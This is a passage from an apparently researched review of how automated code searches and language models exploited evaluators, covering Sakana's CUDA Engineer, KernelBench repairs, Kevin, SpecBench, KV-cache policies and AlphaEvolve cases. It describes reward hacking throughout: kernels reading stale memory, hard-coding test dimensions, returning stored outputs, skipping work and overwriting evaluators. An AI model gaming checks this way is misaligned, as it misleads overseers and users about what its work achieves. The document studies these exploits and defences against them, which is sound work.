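| Median speedup over compiled PyTorch | 2.53 | 1.38 | 1.19 |

A value below 1 is a slowdown, so the typical released kernel was slower than the PyTorch code it was meant to replace. The repeated search did much better, which suggests that the method works and that the faulty harness had led it to poor kernels.

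The fall from 63 successful tasks to 22 doesn't mean that 41 kernels were fake. Guo and colleagues warn that Sakana's figures came from a closed-source script and aren't comparable with their own. About a dozen of Sakana's kernels for these tasks had reported speedups between 1.00 and 1.02, so a small difference in timing could make them count as failures. The memory exploit's share of the fall is also unclear. Guo and colleagues describe the first column as affected by reward hacking, but the same numbers appear in the report that Sakana revised after repairing its harness.

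The repeat was not an exact copy either. Guo and colleagues left out the step of combining kernels because the original report gave no prompts for it. They also used KernelBench's tasks unchanged, including those on which a kernel can too easily look fast. These tasks may account for part of the high median of 2.94 among the successes.

Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (2026), in *KernelFoundry*, applied a stricter correctness test to Sakana's fastest kernel for each of the 229 tasks, and 53 (23%) failed. This gives a better idea of how many released kernels were wrong, but a kernel could fail the test for reasons other than the memory exploit, such as poor precision.

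KernelBench accepted absolute errors of up to 0.01, a tolerance too loose for operations with small outputs. Softmax, for example, turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. For a list of 10,000 numbers, the fractions average 0.0001, so a kernel that returned only zeros would usually pass. Wiedemann and colleagues instead required the error to be less than 1% of the correct value for 99% of the outputs.

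They then chose 20 tasks from each of the first two levels, using only tasks for which Sakana's kernel had passed the stricter test, and timed those kernels on an older GPU, the Nvidia RTX A6000:

| Task set | Average speedup, Sakana | Average speedup, retimed | Faster than PyTorch, Sakana | Faster than PyTorch, retimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, basic operations | 1.42 | 1.01 | 70% | 40% |
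| Level 2, short sequences | 1.59 | 1.61 | 100% | 85% |

Since every kernel here was correct, the drop at level 1 must have other causes, such as the change of GPU, newer software or a different way of timing. At level 2, where a kernel can save time by fusing operations, the average speedup persisted despite these changes. This is the best independent evidence that some of the CUDA Engineer's gains were real, but it applies only to correct kernels for sound tasks, and the speedups are far below 10x or 100x.

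### Tasks that made speedups easy

A correct kernel can still have a misleading speedup if the task is flawed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had pointed out around 40 problematic KernelBench tasks shortly before Sakana's announcement. Lange and colleagues knew of this work but kept all the tasks to compare their results with KernelBench's.

Sakana's researchers later examined the tasks themselves. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, flagged a task if it had any of these faults:

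- All its outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01.
- Its outputs varied by less than 0.01 when the random inputs and network weights changed.
- Its outputs were nearly uniform along one dimension.
- Changing the inputs alone altered the outputs by less than 0.01.
- A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged that the PyTorch code was inefficient or did unnecessary work.

They flagged 88 of the 200 tasks in the first two levels. They also ran a newer version of their search on all 200 and found kernels with apparent speedups of 50 to 120 times on flawed tasks.

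One of these tasks applies a three-dimensional convolution, averages the results over all channels, adds a constant, and takes a softmax over a dimension with only one entry. The softmax of a single number x is eˣ ÷ eˣ, which is always 1. The last two steps apply the tanh function and multiply by a fixed scale, so every output is tanh(1) times that scale, whatever the input. The fastest kernel returned this value directly, for a speedup of about 124 times. Its code still contained the convolution but never used the result, and a compiler can delete unused calculations.

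This kernel gives the right answer for essentially every input, so it would have passed even an exact check. The fault was in the task, which required a long calculation that had no effect on the output.

Another task applies a convolution and group normalisation, then averages the result. Group normalisation shifts each group of numbers so that its mean is zero, then multiplies each channel by a weight and adds an offset. If the weights are all equal, as they are before training, the average depends only on the offsets, so a kernel can skip the convolution here too. Sakana's revised report lists a speedup of about 85 times for this task, which may have come from such a shortcut.

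The diagonal matrix task has a different fault. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, so multiplying by it scales each row of the other matrix by one number. For matrices of size 1,000 × 1,000, this takes a million multiplications. KernelBench's PyTorch code instead builds the full diagonal matrix and does an ordinary matrix multiplication, which takes a billion. A kernel that scaled the rows directly was 51 times as fast. It did the task properly, but a programmer could have got most of the gain by changing one line of PyTorch.

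Sakana's largest advertised gains came from tasks like these. In the highlights of the revised report, four kernels are more than ten times as fast as native PyTorch:

| Task | Reported speedup |
|---|---|
| Convolution, group normalisation and average | 84.7 |
| Convolution, average and softmax of one number | 84.0 |
| Multiplication by a diagonal matrix | 56.8 |
| Matrix multiplication followed by sums, maximums and averages | 21.1 |

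Sakana's own researchers later flagged all four tasks.

Removing the flagged tasks lowered the newer search's average speedup from 3.13 to 1.49. In an average over 200 tasks, a single false speedup of 124 adds about 0.6.

The lower figure may be too harsh. About 60 of the 88 tasks were on the list only because the language model had judged their PyTorch code inefficient, and Wiedemann and colleagues found that some of these judgments were wrong. They also argue that an inefficient baseline doesn't make a comparison unfair. A kernel that beats an inefficient baseline saves time for anyone running that code, though it may take little skill to write. They consider the third test too strict as well, since outputs can be similar along a short dimension for harmless reasons. Using only the first, second and fourth tests would have kept 223 of KernelBench's 250 tasks.

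### A stricter benchmark

Sakana's researchers built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, with tasks from real networks, such as the language model Llama, ResNet-18 and a small network that recognises handwritten digits. These are its main changes:

| Weakness of KernelBench | Change in robust-kbench |
|---|---|
| One input size for each task | Correctness tests on several input sizes |
| One way of setting the network's weights | Several ways, with random offsets instead of zeros |
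| Absolute errors of up to 0.01 accepted | Absolute and relative tolerances of 0.00001 |
| Timings of small kernels distorted by delays on the main processor | 25 warm-up runs, then an average of 2,000 timed runs, with other timing methods as a check |
| Forward pass only | Some backward passes as well |

The forward pass computes a network's output, and the backward pass computes how to adjust its weights during training.

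Varying the weights matters because a kernel can rely on their starting values. If a layer's offsets all begin at zero, a kernel that skips adding them still gives the right answer and runs faster. With random offsets, its output is wrong. Testing several input sizes similarly rules out kernels that work for only one size.

The new system also has language models inspect each kernel before it runs on the GPU. One looks for code that won't compile, another for faulty memory access, and a third for numerical errors. The system writes eight kernels at a time and sends the four with the most approvals to the hardware tests. The inspectors were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time on the balanced sets of 30 kernels used to tune their prompts, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They are far too unreliable to give a final verdict, but they only decide which kernels to test first. With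 the inspectors, the share of tested forward-pass kernels that were valid rose from 55–70% to 80–85%.

### The gains that remained

For the 12 operations with published results, Lange and colleagues report these speedups on an H100:

| Operation | Over native PyTorch | Over compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 12.52 | 0.18 |
| RMS normalisation (Llama) | 3.93 | 2.39 |
| Feedforward block (Llama) | 1.00 | 1.02 |
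| ResNet block | 2.49 | 2.59 |
| Convolution, ReLU and pooling | 3.40 | 5.49 |
| Linear layer | 2.21 | 6.16 |
| Linear layer and ReLU | 2.65 | 5.58 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.91 | 24.87 |
| Linear layer, backward | 1.19 | 1.84 |
| Linear layer and ReLU, backward | 1.20 | 1.87 |
| Max pooling, backward | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Cross-entropy loss, backward | 0.97 | 1.98 |

The two largest speedups depend entirely on which version of PyTorch is the baseline. The layer normalisation kernel is 12.5 times as fast as native PyTorch but more than five times slower than compiled PyTorch. The cross-entropy kernel is 25 times as fast as compiled PyTorch but slower than native PyTorch.

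A user could choose whichever version of PyTorch is faster, so the lower number in each row is the fairer measure. By that measure, eight of the 12 kernels are faster than PyTorch. The median speedup of all 12 is about 1.2, and the maximum is 3.4. These gains are modest, but a speedup of 2 is valuable for an operation that a network performs constantly.

On most operations, the search found faster kernels than the best of 40 written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone. For convolution, ReLU and pooling, the search reached a speedup of 3.40 over native PyTorch, compared with 2.20 for Claude. The search did not beat Claude on the cross-entropy loss, where Claude's speedup was 1.83.

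Many of the kernels' speedups also depended on the GPU and the input size. The ResNet block's speedup over native PyTorch fell from 2.49 on the H100 to 1.34 on an RTX 4090 and 1.40 on an A6000. The backward max pooling kernel was slower than native PyTorch on both of those GPUs. The search measured speed on only one input size, although the benchmark tests correctness on several. On other sizes, the kernels for layer normalisation and for the linear layer with ReLU lost some of their advantage, while the ResNet kernel kept its advantage.

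Wiedemann and colleagues retimed the 12 kernels on an A6000 and found an average speedup of 8.9, compared with 15.6 in the Sakana results they list. Neither average is a good guide to a typical kernel's speedup. The native column above averages 2.8, so the 15.6 must come from a different set of measurements. In the retest, the times for backward passes included PyTorch's overhead for the reference but not for the kernel, which made the kernels look faster than they were. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values, was 3.5.

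## Repairing the evaluators of machine-written code

After Sakana AI's false speedups, several groups tried to build evaluators that machine-written programs couldn't exploit. Their repairs stopped most of the exploits they knew about, but new ones appeared, and some repairs also rejected good programs.

### Known exploits and impossible speeds

The Stanford researchers behind KernelBench released a repaired version of the benchmark. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists four common exploits:

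- The program calls a ready-made PyTorch or Nvidia routine instead of a kernel of its own.
- The program contains a new kernel but never runs it.
- The kernel does nothing, and the harness reads the reference's answer from reused memory, as in Sakana's case.
- The kernel works in one of the GPU's queues while the harness times another, so the clock stops too early.

The lab also recommends checking whether a reported speed is physically possible, using the same kind of calculation that showed Sakana's 150-fold speedup to be implausible. To multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers, an H100 needs at least 0.138 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 0.029 milliseconds to move the data. A kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds, the larger of the two, either skipped work or was timed incorrectly.

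This check requires no knowledge of the exploit, but it catches only extreme cases. If PyTorch took 0.2 milliseconds, a kernel that skipped a quarter of the work and finished in 0.15 milliseconds would pass.

The lab repaired many of the tasks too. Dozens had taken only microseconds, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel hid the difference between good and bad kernels. The lab enlarged these tasks to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. For example, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The lab also reordered operations that cancelled each other out, and added an optional function that draws test inputs from a wider variety of distributions. It still warns that after each patch "new ones emerge, often even harder to detect", and advises people to inspect any kernel with a high score.

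### Rules against copying

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, describe a language model that they trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels. An incorrect kernel scored zero, and a correct one scored

0.3 + (PyTorch's time ÷ the kernel's time).

Copying the PyTorch code therefore scored about 1.3, while a genuine kernel that ran at half PyTorch's speed scored only 0.8. The training method also compares each attempt with others at the same task, so when every genuine attempt failed, it reinforced only copying.

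In early experiments, a small model with 7 billion parameters often copied the reference. Sometimes it wrapped a broken kernel in a `try` statement that fell back on PyTorch, or wrote a program that inherited the reference's method. The researchers then gave a score of zero to any answer containing PyTorch's network functions or the words `try`, `except` or `pass`. They also ran each candidate before the reference, so that the right answer wasn't yet in memory.

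Switching to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, helped because it could solve more of the tasks without exploiting loopholes. But it exploited another one in tasks that combined a convolution with simpler operations. It fused the simple operations and left the convolution, the part most worth optimising, to PyTorch. The researchers closed this loophole with a stricter ban on PyTorch functions.

Training raised the share of 100 evaluation tasks that the model could solve from 56% to 82%, and its average speedup from 0.53 to 1.10. These figures use the best of 16 runs for each task and count a failure as zero. With the rules in place, legitimate programs evidently still earned enough reward for the model to learn, but Baronio and colleagues don't report how many exploits the rules missed. Rules that check for particular words take little compute and are predictable, but they also reject programs with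 a harmless `try` statement.

### A fairer baseline and hidden tests

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changed both the baseline and the correctness test. In May 2026 the researchers tested seven language models on KernelBench. Each model wrote five kernels per task without feedback, and only the fastest correct one counted.

KernelBench's baseline had been slower than it needed to be. Recent Nvidia GPUs have Tensor Cores, units that multiply matrices much faster than the ordinary ones. PyTorch can use them for 32-bit numbers if the programmer turns on TF32, a mode that rounds the numbers slightly. KernelBench had left it off, so a kernel that used TF32 could show a large speedup that any PyTorch user could get with one line of code. Zhang and colleagues turned TF32 on in the baseline.

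The old correctness test used random inputs between 0 and 1. The new one adds three hidden versions of those inputs, multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and a kernel must pass with all four sets of inputs.

The negative inputs exposed the most extreme exploit. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU program that checked whether its input had the dimensions used in the test. If so, the program returned the input unchanged, which is the right answer when no number is negative. Otherwise it ran a kernel that computed ReLU. The original evaluator recorded a 374-fold speedup. Testing with other dimensions, as Sakana's robust-kbench does, would have missed this exploit because the program computed ReLU correctly at those dimensions.

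The physical check would have caught it too. The input has 4,096 × 393,216 numbers. Reading them and writing the result means moving about 12.9 gigabytes, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200 GPU used in these tests. A kernel that did all this work could be 374 times as fast as PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second.

With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were typically slower than PyTorch. The other six models averaged between 0.47 and 0.80. On single operations (level 1), the hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline lowered it further to 0.90. On short sequences of operations (level 2), nearly all of the drop came from the new baseline, which lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88. The hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85.

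Most of the fall therefore did not come from exploits, since a kernel that uses TF32 does perform the task. The new averages also don't show that the models can't write fast kernels. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, and it averaged 1.63 on level 2 in BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default. On one task it left the matrix multiplication to Nvidia's library and fused the four steps after it. This kernel ran at 0.21 times PyTorch's speed with TF32 and 1.70 times with BF16, where the multiplication takes less time and fusion therefore saves a larger share of the total. A strict ban on library routines, like the one used to train Kevin, could rule out this sensible design.

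The new baseline is still generous in one respect, because it is native PyTorch and not the compiled version.

Zhang and colleagues also removed three tasks whose answer is always zero. One of them replaces every positive number with zero and then every negative number with zero. GPT-5.5 exploited this by returning zeros, for a 235-fold speedup. Testing on hidden inputs can't expose such a shortcut, because zero is the right answer for every input.

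### The kernels that still passed

To look for remaining exploits, Zhang and colleagues examined the 453 kernels that passed every test and beat the new baseline. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read the code of each one. Both flagged the same six. The researchers inspected these and judged two to be legitimate and four to be genuine exploits:

- Kimi K2.6's kernel for an average loss matched each prediction with the wrong target. Because the test predictions were random and unrelated to the targets, the average over a billion pairs hardly changed.
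- GPT-5.5's kernel for running products stopped multiplying once the product reached zero.
- Gemini 3 Flash's kernel divided by a constant instead of calculating the length of a vector. The constant is correct unless one of the vector's parts is empty.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6's version of a recurrent network started from zeros instead of random numbers. After 512 steps the starting values had almost no effect.

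Only the first is clearly wrong on ordinary inputs, and it looks like a common programming mistake. The second seems to be correct for all finite numbers, since any finite number multiplied by zero is zero. It differs from PyTorch only if an infinite or undefined value comes after the product reaches zero. But its speedup depends on the test inputs, for which the product reaches zero within about 150 steps.

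The count of four may also be too low. Claude alone flagged eight more kernels, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect algebraic simplifications that happened to pass the hidden tests. They left these out of the count because GPT-5.5 hadn't flagged them.

For the four tasks with exploits, the researchers removed the test inputs and exact dimensions from the prompts and had the models try again. None of the new kernels contained the same exploit. This is weak evidence that the repair works, because there were only four tasks and no comparison with second attempts from the original prompts.

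### Public and private scores

A search has many more chances to exploit an evaluator than a model that writes five kernels without feedback. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a search improves its visible score without improving a hidden one.

The study used 43 KernelBench tasks and ten from ALE-Bench, a collection of problems such as scheduling and packing. For kernels, the public score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the private score was the training speed of a whole network that used it. For ALE-Bench, the public score came from a few test cases and the private score from the full set. Each search ran for 100 steps and was repeated three times.

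The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private one didn't, or if the private test failed. By this definition, the overall rates were 73.8% for kernels and 46.8% for ALE-Bench. These totals include searches in which the model reviewed its own work. Without such reviews, the rates were:

| Model | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
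| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The paper also reports that reward hacking on kernels rose from 26.4% after ten steps to 57.8% after 100. The 57.8% is well below the overall 73.8%, so the two figures must measure different things. The rise still suggests that real improvements tend to come early and that longer searches increasingly improve only the public score.

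The definition is too broad to show how many of these results were exploits. Suppose an operation takes 1% of a network's training time. A kernel that does it correctly in half the time makes training only about 0.5% faster, and random variation in the timing could hide that gain. The study would then count a correct kernel as reward hacking. But the private test does catch real defects that the public one misses, such as a kernel that makes the network impossible to train.

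In some searches, the model periodically looked back over its changes and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the evaluator. Any warning went into later prompts, but the scores stayed the same. The results, averaged over the three models, were erratic:

| When the model reviewed its search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After about 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
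| After about 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After about 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The improvement on kernels from reviewing 15% of the steps may be due to chance, since reviewing 10% or 20% didn't help and there is no obvious reason for the difference. Reviewing each new best score lowered the rate by 19 percentage points on kernels but raised it by 21 on ALE-Bench. One likely problem is that the search still selected programs by their public scores, so it could keep an exploit even after a warning.

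### A load balancer that ignored most experts

Similar exploits appeared in searches for better computer systems. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied three open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve to ten of these search problems.

One problem concerned language models made of many smaller networks, called experts, each of which handles some of the text. The program had to copy busy experts and spread them across GPUs so that no GPU had much more work than the others. Its score combined how evenly it spread the work with how fast the program itself ran.

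One candidate balanced the load very well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The evaluator measured balance but didn't check that every expert was placed, so the researchers added a rule that each expert must have at least one copy. The best program they report spread the load as evenly as an unpublished program from a leading AI company and ran 13 times as fast, in 1.5 milliseconds instead of 19.5.

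Cheng and colleagues argue that computer systems suit this kind of search partly because correctness is easy to check, citing load balancing as an example. The missing check was easy to write once they had seen the exploit.

In another problem, the program had to find a cheap way to copy data between cloud providers. One candidate didn't send some of the data, which cut the cost by 90%. The evaluator should have checked that all the data arrived.

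### A cache policy that deleted nothing

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searches for ways to save memory in language models. As a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the KV cache. For long prompts, this cache can take up more memory than the model itself. The evolved program, or policy, chooses which tokens to keep in the cache.

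Two evolved policies scored 95.6 on a reading test when they were supposed to delete 88% of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with its full cache, so deleting most of it seemed to do almost no harm. In fact, neither policy had deleted anything. The change was tiny:

```python
keep = np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # original: the k best tokens
keep = np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # evolved: every token
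```

The function `argpartition` rearranges the tokens so that the best *k* come last, and `[-k:]` selects those *k*. The evolved policy omitted the selection, so it returned the whole list. With four tokens scoring 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 and a limit of two, the original keeps the second and fourth tokens, while the evolved version keeps all four.

The evaluator had never checked the length of the list. The researchers added a check that the policy returns exactly the allowed number of tokens, with no repeats and none from outside the prompt. They also restored the missing selection in both policies, and the scores then fell to 68.2 and 27.0. The best existing policy in the same comparison scored 70.6, and a policy from one of the team's other searches scored 84.6.

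The new check couldn't be the same for every policy, because some policies keep or delete tokens in blocks of 20 and can't always match the limit exactly. For these, the evaluator lets the program's selection step determine the number of tokens, which is safe only if the search can't change that step.

### Hidden inputs

Hidden tests can reveal an exploit without preventing the search from selecting it. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents worked on 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the hidden tests, which combined those features. These experiments are separate from the earlier study of public and private scores, which the paper reprints as an appendix.

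One task required an agent to write a C compiler. The search first produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search later selected a 2,900-line table instead, which recognised the visible test programs and returned their stored outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The hidden tests exposed the exploit only after the search had passed over the genuine compiler.

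Choosing candidates by their hidden-test results would avoid this, but the search could then gradually adapt to those tests too. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn about telling models which hidden tests a kernel failed.

Another option is to make the visible tests more thorough. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between results on the visible and hidden tests fell from 35 to 9 percentage points for a database program. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed for several other tasks.

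A large gap between visible and hidden test scores doesn't necessarily mean that an agent exploited the tests. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that agents more often wrote features that worked separately but not together. A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision passed 97.8% of the visible tests but 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. Its developers had relied on a test suite that contained only valid programs. Any number of hidden tests would have missed the problem if they too had contained only valid programs.

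### Parameters supplied at run time

Some exploits depend on a candidate using or changing a number that belongs to the evaluator. In one of Cheng and colleagues' problems, the program assigned language models to GPUs with limited memory. A candidate deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the program caught the resulting error and continued without a limit. If the evaluator had kept its own copy of the limit and checked the final assignment against it, deleting the variable would not have helped.

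An evaluator that supplies the number at run time also has to check the result, because a program can ignore the number, as the cache policies did with their limit.

Hiding a kernel's dimensions until run time would prevent a program like the ReLU exploit from recognising the test. But it would also slow down legitimate kernels, because a compiler can produce faster code when it knows in advance how many times a loop will repeat. In one example from Kevin, fixing the size of a convolution's filter raised the speedup from 1.19 to 1.93. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the dimensions fixed and vary only the values. For the same reason, they cleared the two legitimate kernels that both reviewing models had flagged, since the only problem with them was that the test's dimensions were written into their loops.

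### Limits on what the search may edit

Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the language model could rewrite whole files instead of making small edits. They illustrate this with two cases, the deleted memory limit and the unsent data, but don't give rates. They recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. They also recommend first removing any code that the search has no reason to change.

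Small edits protect the rest of the file only if the software enforces the boundary. Cheng and colleagues write that small edits would have protected the memory limit because the limit can be placed outside the editable section. But Poudel and colleagues found that OpenEvolve, one of the systems Cheng and colleagues used, didn't enforce the boundary. The markers around the editable section didn't prevent edits elsewhere, and the standard prompt didn't mention them.

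In a long run with OpenEvolve, the search found a policy that scored about 90.7 in a test that required deleting 83% of the cache. Nearly 200 steps later, an edit outside the markers removed the same `[-k:]` from the selection code. The score rose to about 95.6, again because the policy kept the whole cache, and the search replaced the genuine policy with this one. Poudel and colleagues recommend stating the boundary in the prompt and having the software reject any edit that crosses it.

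Even an enforced boundary wouldn't have stopped the load balancer, because it needed only bad values for the experts' weights. The check on the final result would therefore have been necessary anyway.

### Review by a second model

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a system called Vesper. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second agent reads its code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper never uses a flagged candidate as the starting point for new ones. The self-reviews in the study of public and private scores, by contrast, only added warnings to the prompts.

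Vesper's test problem was to fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. A program can check such an arrangement by testing all 325 pairs of circles for overlap and confirming that each circle is inside the square. If that program runs where the agents can't change it, a reviewer adds little. Reviewers are more useful for kernels and other programs that have no practical exact check.

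Ishibashi and colleagues found that more capable models exploited the scoring more often. But while training Kevin, Baronio and colleagues saw frequent exploits from a small model that couldn't do the tasks. In SpecBench, stronger models also had smaller gaps between visible and hidden results. These findings can all be true, because a weak model may exploit an evaluator when it can't earn a reward by doing the task, while a strong one can find exploits that a weaker model would miss. SpecBench's gaps also include ordinary failures, which become less common as models improve.

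The 453 fast kernels in KernelBench-Verified give some idea of how reliable reviewers are. Claude and GPT-5.5 agreed on six, and flagged 42 others separately:

| Rule | Kernels rejected | Judged wrong or exploitative | Legitimate or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if both models object | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Reject if either model objects | 48 | 12 | 36 |

The 12 known problems are the four exploits and Claude's eight incorrect simplifications. Most of the 36 concern rare cases, such as how a kernel treats undefined values. Requiring agreement misses eight of the 12. Acting on any objection rejects three kernels with uncertain or no faults for each bad one. Nobody checked the other 405 kernels by hand, so both rules may have missed more problems.

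In a search, hundreds of later candidates can copy an exploit that goes undetected, which is a reason to reject too much rather than too little. But wrongly rejecting a good candidate also loses everything the search might have developed from it. Cheng and colleagues show how large that loss can be with a program that reordered database tables. One candidate exceeded its 600-second time limit, and their system would normally have discarded it. They instead let the language model repair it, and the new version took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run. A search could handle a reviewer's objections the same way, by asking for a corrected version and scoring it again.

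## Which evaluator properties made the difference

Five properties of an evaluator might explain why some of these searches gave lasting results and others gave false ones:

1. It checks correctness exactly, not on a sample of inputs.
2. Candidates can't reach its memory, clock or code.
3. It settles correctness before it rewards speed or size.
4. Its score measures what people want, against a fair baseline.
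5. Outsiders can cheaply check the result again.

The main cases compare as follows:

| Search | Correctness check | Can candidates reach the evaluator? | Correctness first? | Does the score measure the goal? | Cheap outside recheck? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor, fewest multiplications | exact | no | yes | yes | yes | records, some since beaten |
| AlphaTensor, speed | exact | no | yes | core computation only | needs the same chip | 8.5% and 10.3% faster |
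| AlphaDev, sorting 3–5 numbers | exact | no | scored together | length stands in for speed | yes | short, correct programs |
| FunSearch, cap sets | exact | programs can, point sets can't | yes | yes | yes | 512 points, still the record |
| FunSearch, bin packing | valid packings, sample lists | programs can | yes | only for similar lists | yes | good on similar lists, uneven elsewhere |
| AlphaEvolve, 4 × 4 matrices | exact after rounding | programs can, algorithms can't | yes | yes | yes | 48 multiplications, still the record |
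| AlphaEvolve, triangles in graphs | exact for each graph | programs can, graphs can't | yes | no, then yes after repair | yes | impossible score, then the right answer |
| AlphaEvolve, job scheduling | the scheduler rules out invalid choices | programs can | yes | yes | no | 0.7% of capacity recovered |
| AlphaEvolve, attention kernel | sampled, then expert review | yes | unclear | for one configuration | no | 32% faster |
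| CUDA Engineer | sampled | yes | yes, but exploits passed | often not | yes | many false speedups |

No column in the table separates the lasting results from the false ones. The CUDA Engineer timed only kernels that had passed its correctness test, and Sakana published them for anyone to run, yet some of its results were false. AlphaEvolve's attention kernel shared several of the CUDA Engineer's weaknesses, and nobody has reported a fault in it, though outsiders can't test it. The ten searches differ in too many ways for a count to show which properties mattered, so the best evidence comes from pairs of cases that differ in little besides the property in question.

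### Exact and sampled checks

FunSearch used the same search loop for cap sets and bin packing, and allowed only valid answers in both tasks. A valid cap set is enough to prove that one of its size exists, but a packing rule also has to work on new lists. One of the rules evolved on sample lists came last on every collection that other researchers tried.

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, argues that passing tests alone shows only that a program has met the stated constraints. The packing rules met their constraints. The comparison with cap sets isn't perfect, because there may be no packing rule that does well everywhere. A more varied set of lists might only have led the search to a less interesting rule, close to best fit.

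Some checks fall between exact and sampled. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems. Where the answer is a construction, a program checks that it has every required property. Other problems ask for an exact formula for a quantity that mathematicians can so far only compute numerically. For these, the program compares the formula's value with the computed one, usually to 20 digits.

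A formula derived from theory would almost never match 20 digits by luck, but a search can adjust a formula until it fits. With enough freely chosen whole numbers, a formula can match any 20 digits. HorizonMath therefore shows at most five significant figures in the prompt and has a language model reject answers that contain hard-coded constants. Wang and colleagues still treat a match as a conjecture until someone proves it.

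Kernels often can't be checked exactly, even in principle, because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions changes the result. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) lists four designs that all fit the description "supports FP8", an 8-bit number format, but whose outputs differ by around 1%. A test means little until someone specifies which of these counts as correct and how large an error is acceptable.

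Veit also proposes checking that the evaluator accepts at least one kernel known to be good and rejects at least one that passes basic tests but breaks the specification. Sakana could have tried this with a kernel that writes nothing. On tasks where the reference left its answer in freed memory, the harness could have accepted the empty kernel, which would have exposed the leak before the search began.

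The kind of error an evaluator makes can matter more than the number of errors. Evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model using rewards from automatic checks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of RLVR work, lists an experiment in which performance declined only gradually when up to 15% of verdicts were flipped at random for whole groups of answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites another in which systematic errors caused anything from a delay to a collapse, and the overall error rate didn't predict which. A likely reason is that a model can learn to trigger a systematic error repeatedly, while a random one may not happen again.

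*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* comes closest to a controlled experiment. It starts with an exact checker and weakens it in known ways, so that any damage has an identifiable cause. For the same amount of corruption, a checker that was too lenient did more harm than one that was too strict. This supports rejecting doubtful candidates in a search, although too much strictness also harmed training.

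### Candidates that can reach the evaluator

AlphaTensor's speed experiment and the CUDA Engineer both rewarded measured speed on Nvidia GPUs, and both required a correct answer before speed counted, so rewarding speed was not in itself the mistake. The CUDA Engineer's programs shared a GPU's memory with the reference implementation, so they could read an old answer left there. AlphaTensor produced lists of coefficients, which could not read memory or stop a clock early.

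The two also differ in exactness, but that difference explains less of Sakana's best-known failure. A kernel that computed nothing would have passed even a test on every possible input, as long as the reference's answer was still in memory.

Protecting the evaluator's code doesn't fully prevent exploits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve couldn't edit their evaluation functions, but exploits were still a frequent failure. One participant found that a program had defined its own kind of list and changed what the list's length meant.

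The nine-point cap set evaluator has this weakness. Its last step is to measure the length of the candidate's list in Python. Python counts the members of an ordinary list, but for an object the candidate defined, it runs the candidate's code. Such an object could contain a valid four-point cap set, return a length of four during the checks, and return 1,000 when the evaluator computes the final score. The evaluator would then give a score of 1,000, even though none of its code had changed. Saving the answer as plain numbers and reading it back in a separate program would prevent this.

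When candidates can change the evaluator, exploitation can become almost universal. *Checking the Checkers* reports a training experiment in which the small language model Phi-4-mini could overwrite its evaluator. By the end of training, its exploitation rate was 99.9% and only 1.2% of its first answers were correct. In experiments of this kind, the model's early attempts to exploit the evaluator fail and it returns to doing the task, but it later finds an exploit that works. A lack of successful exploits early in training is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is safe.

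### Settling correctness first

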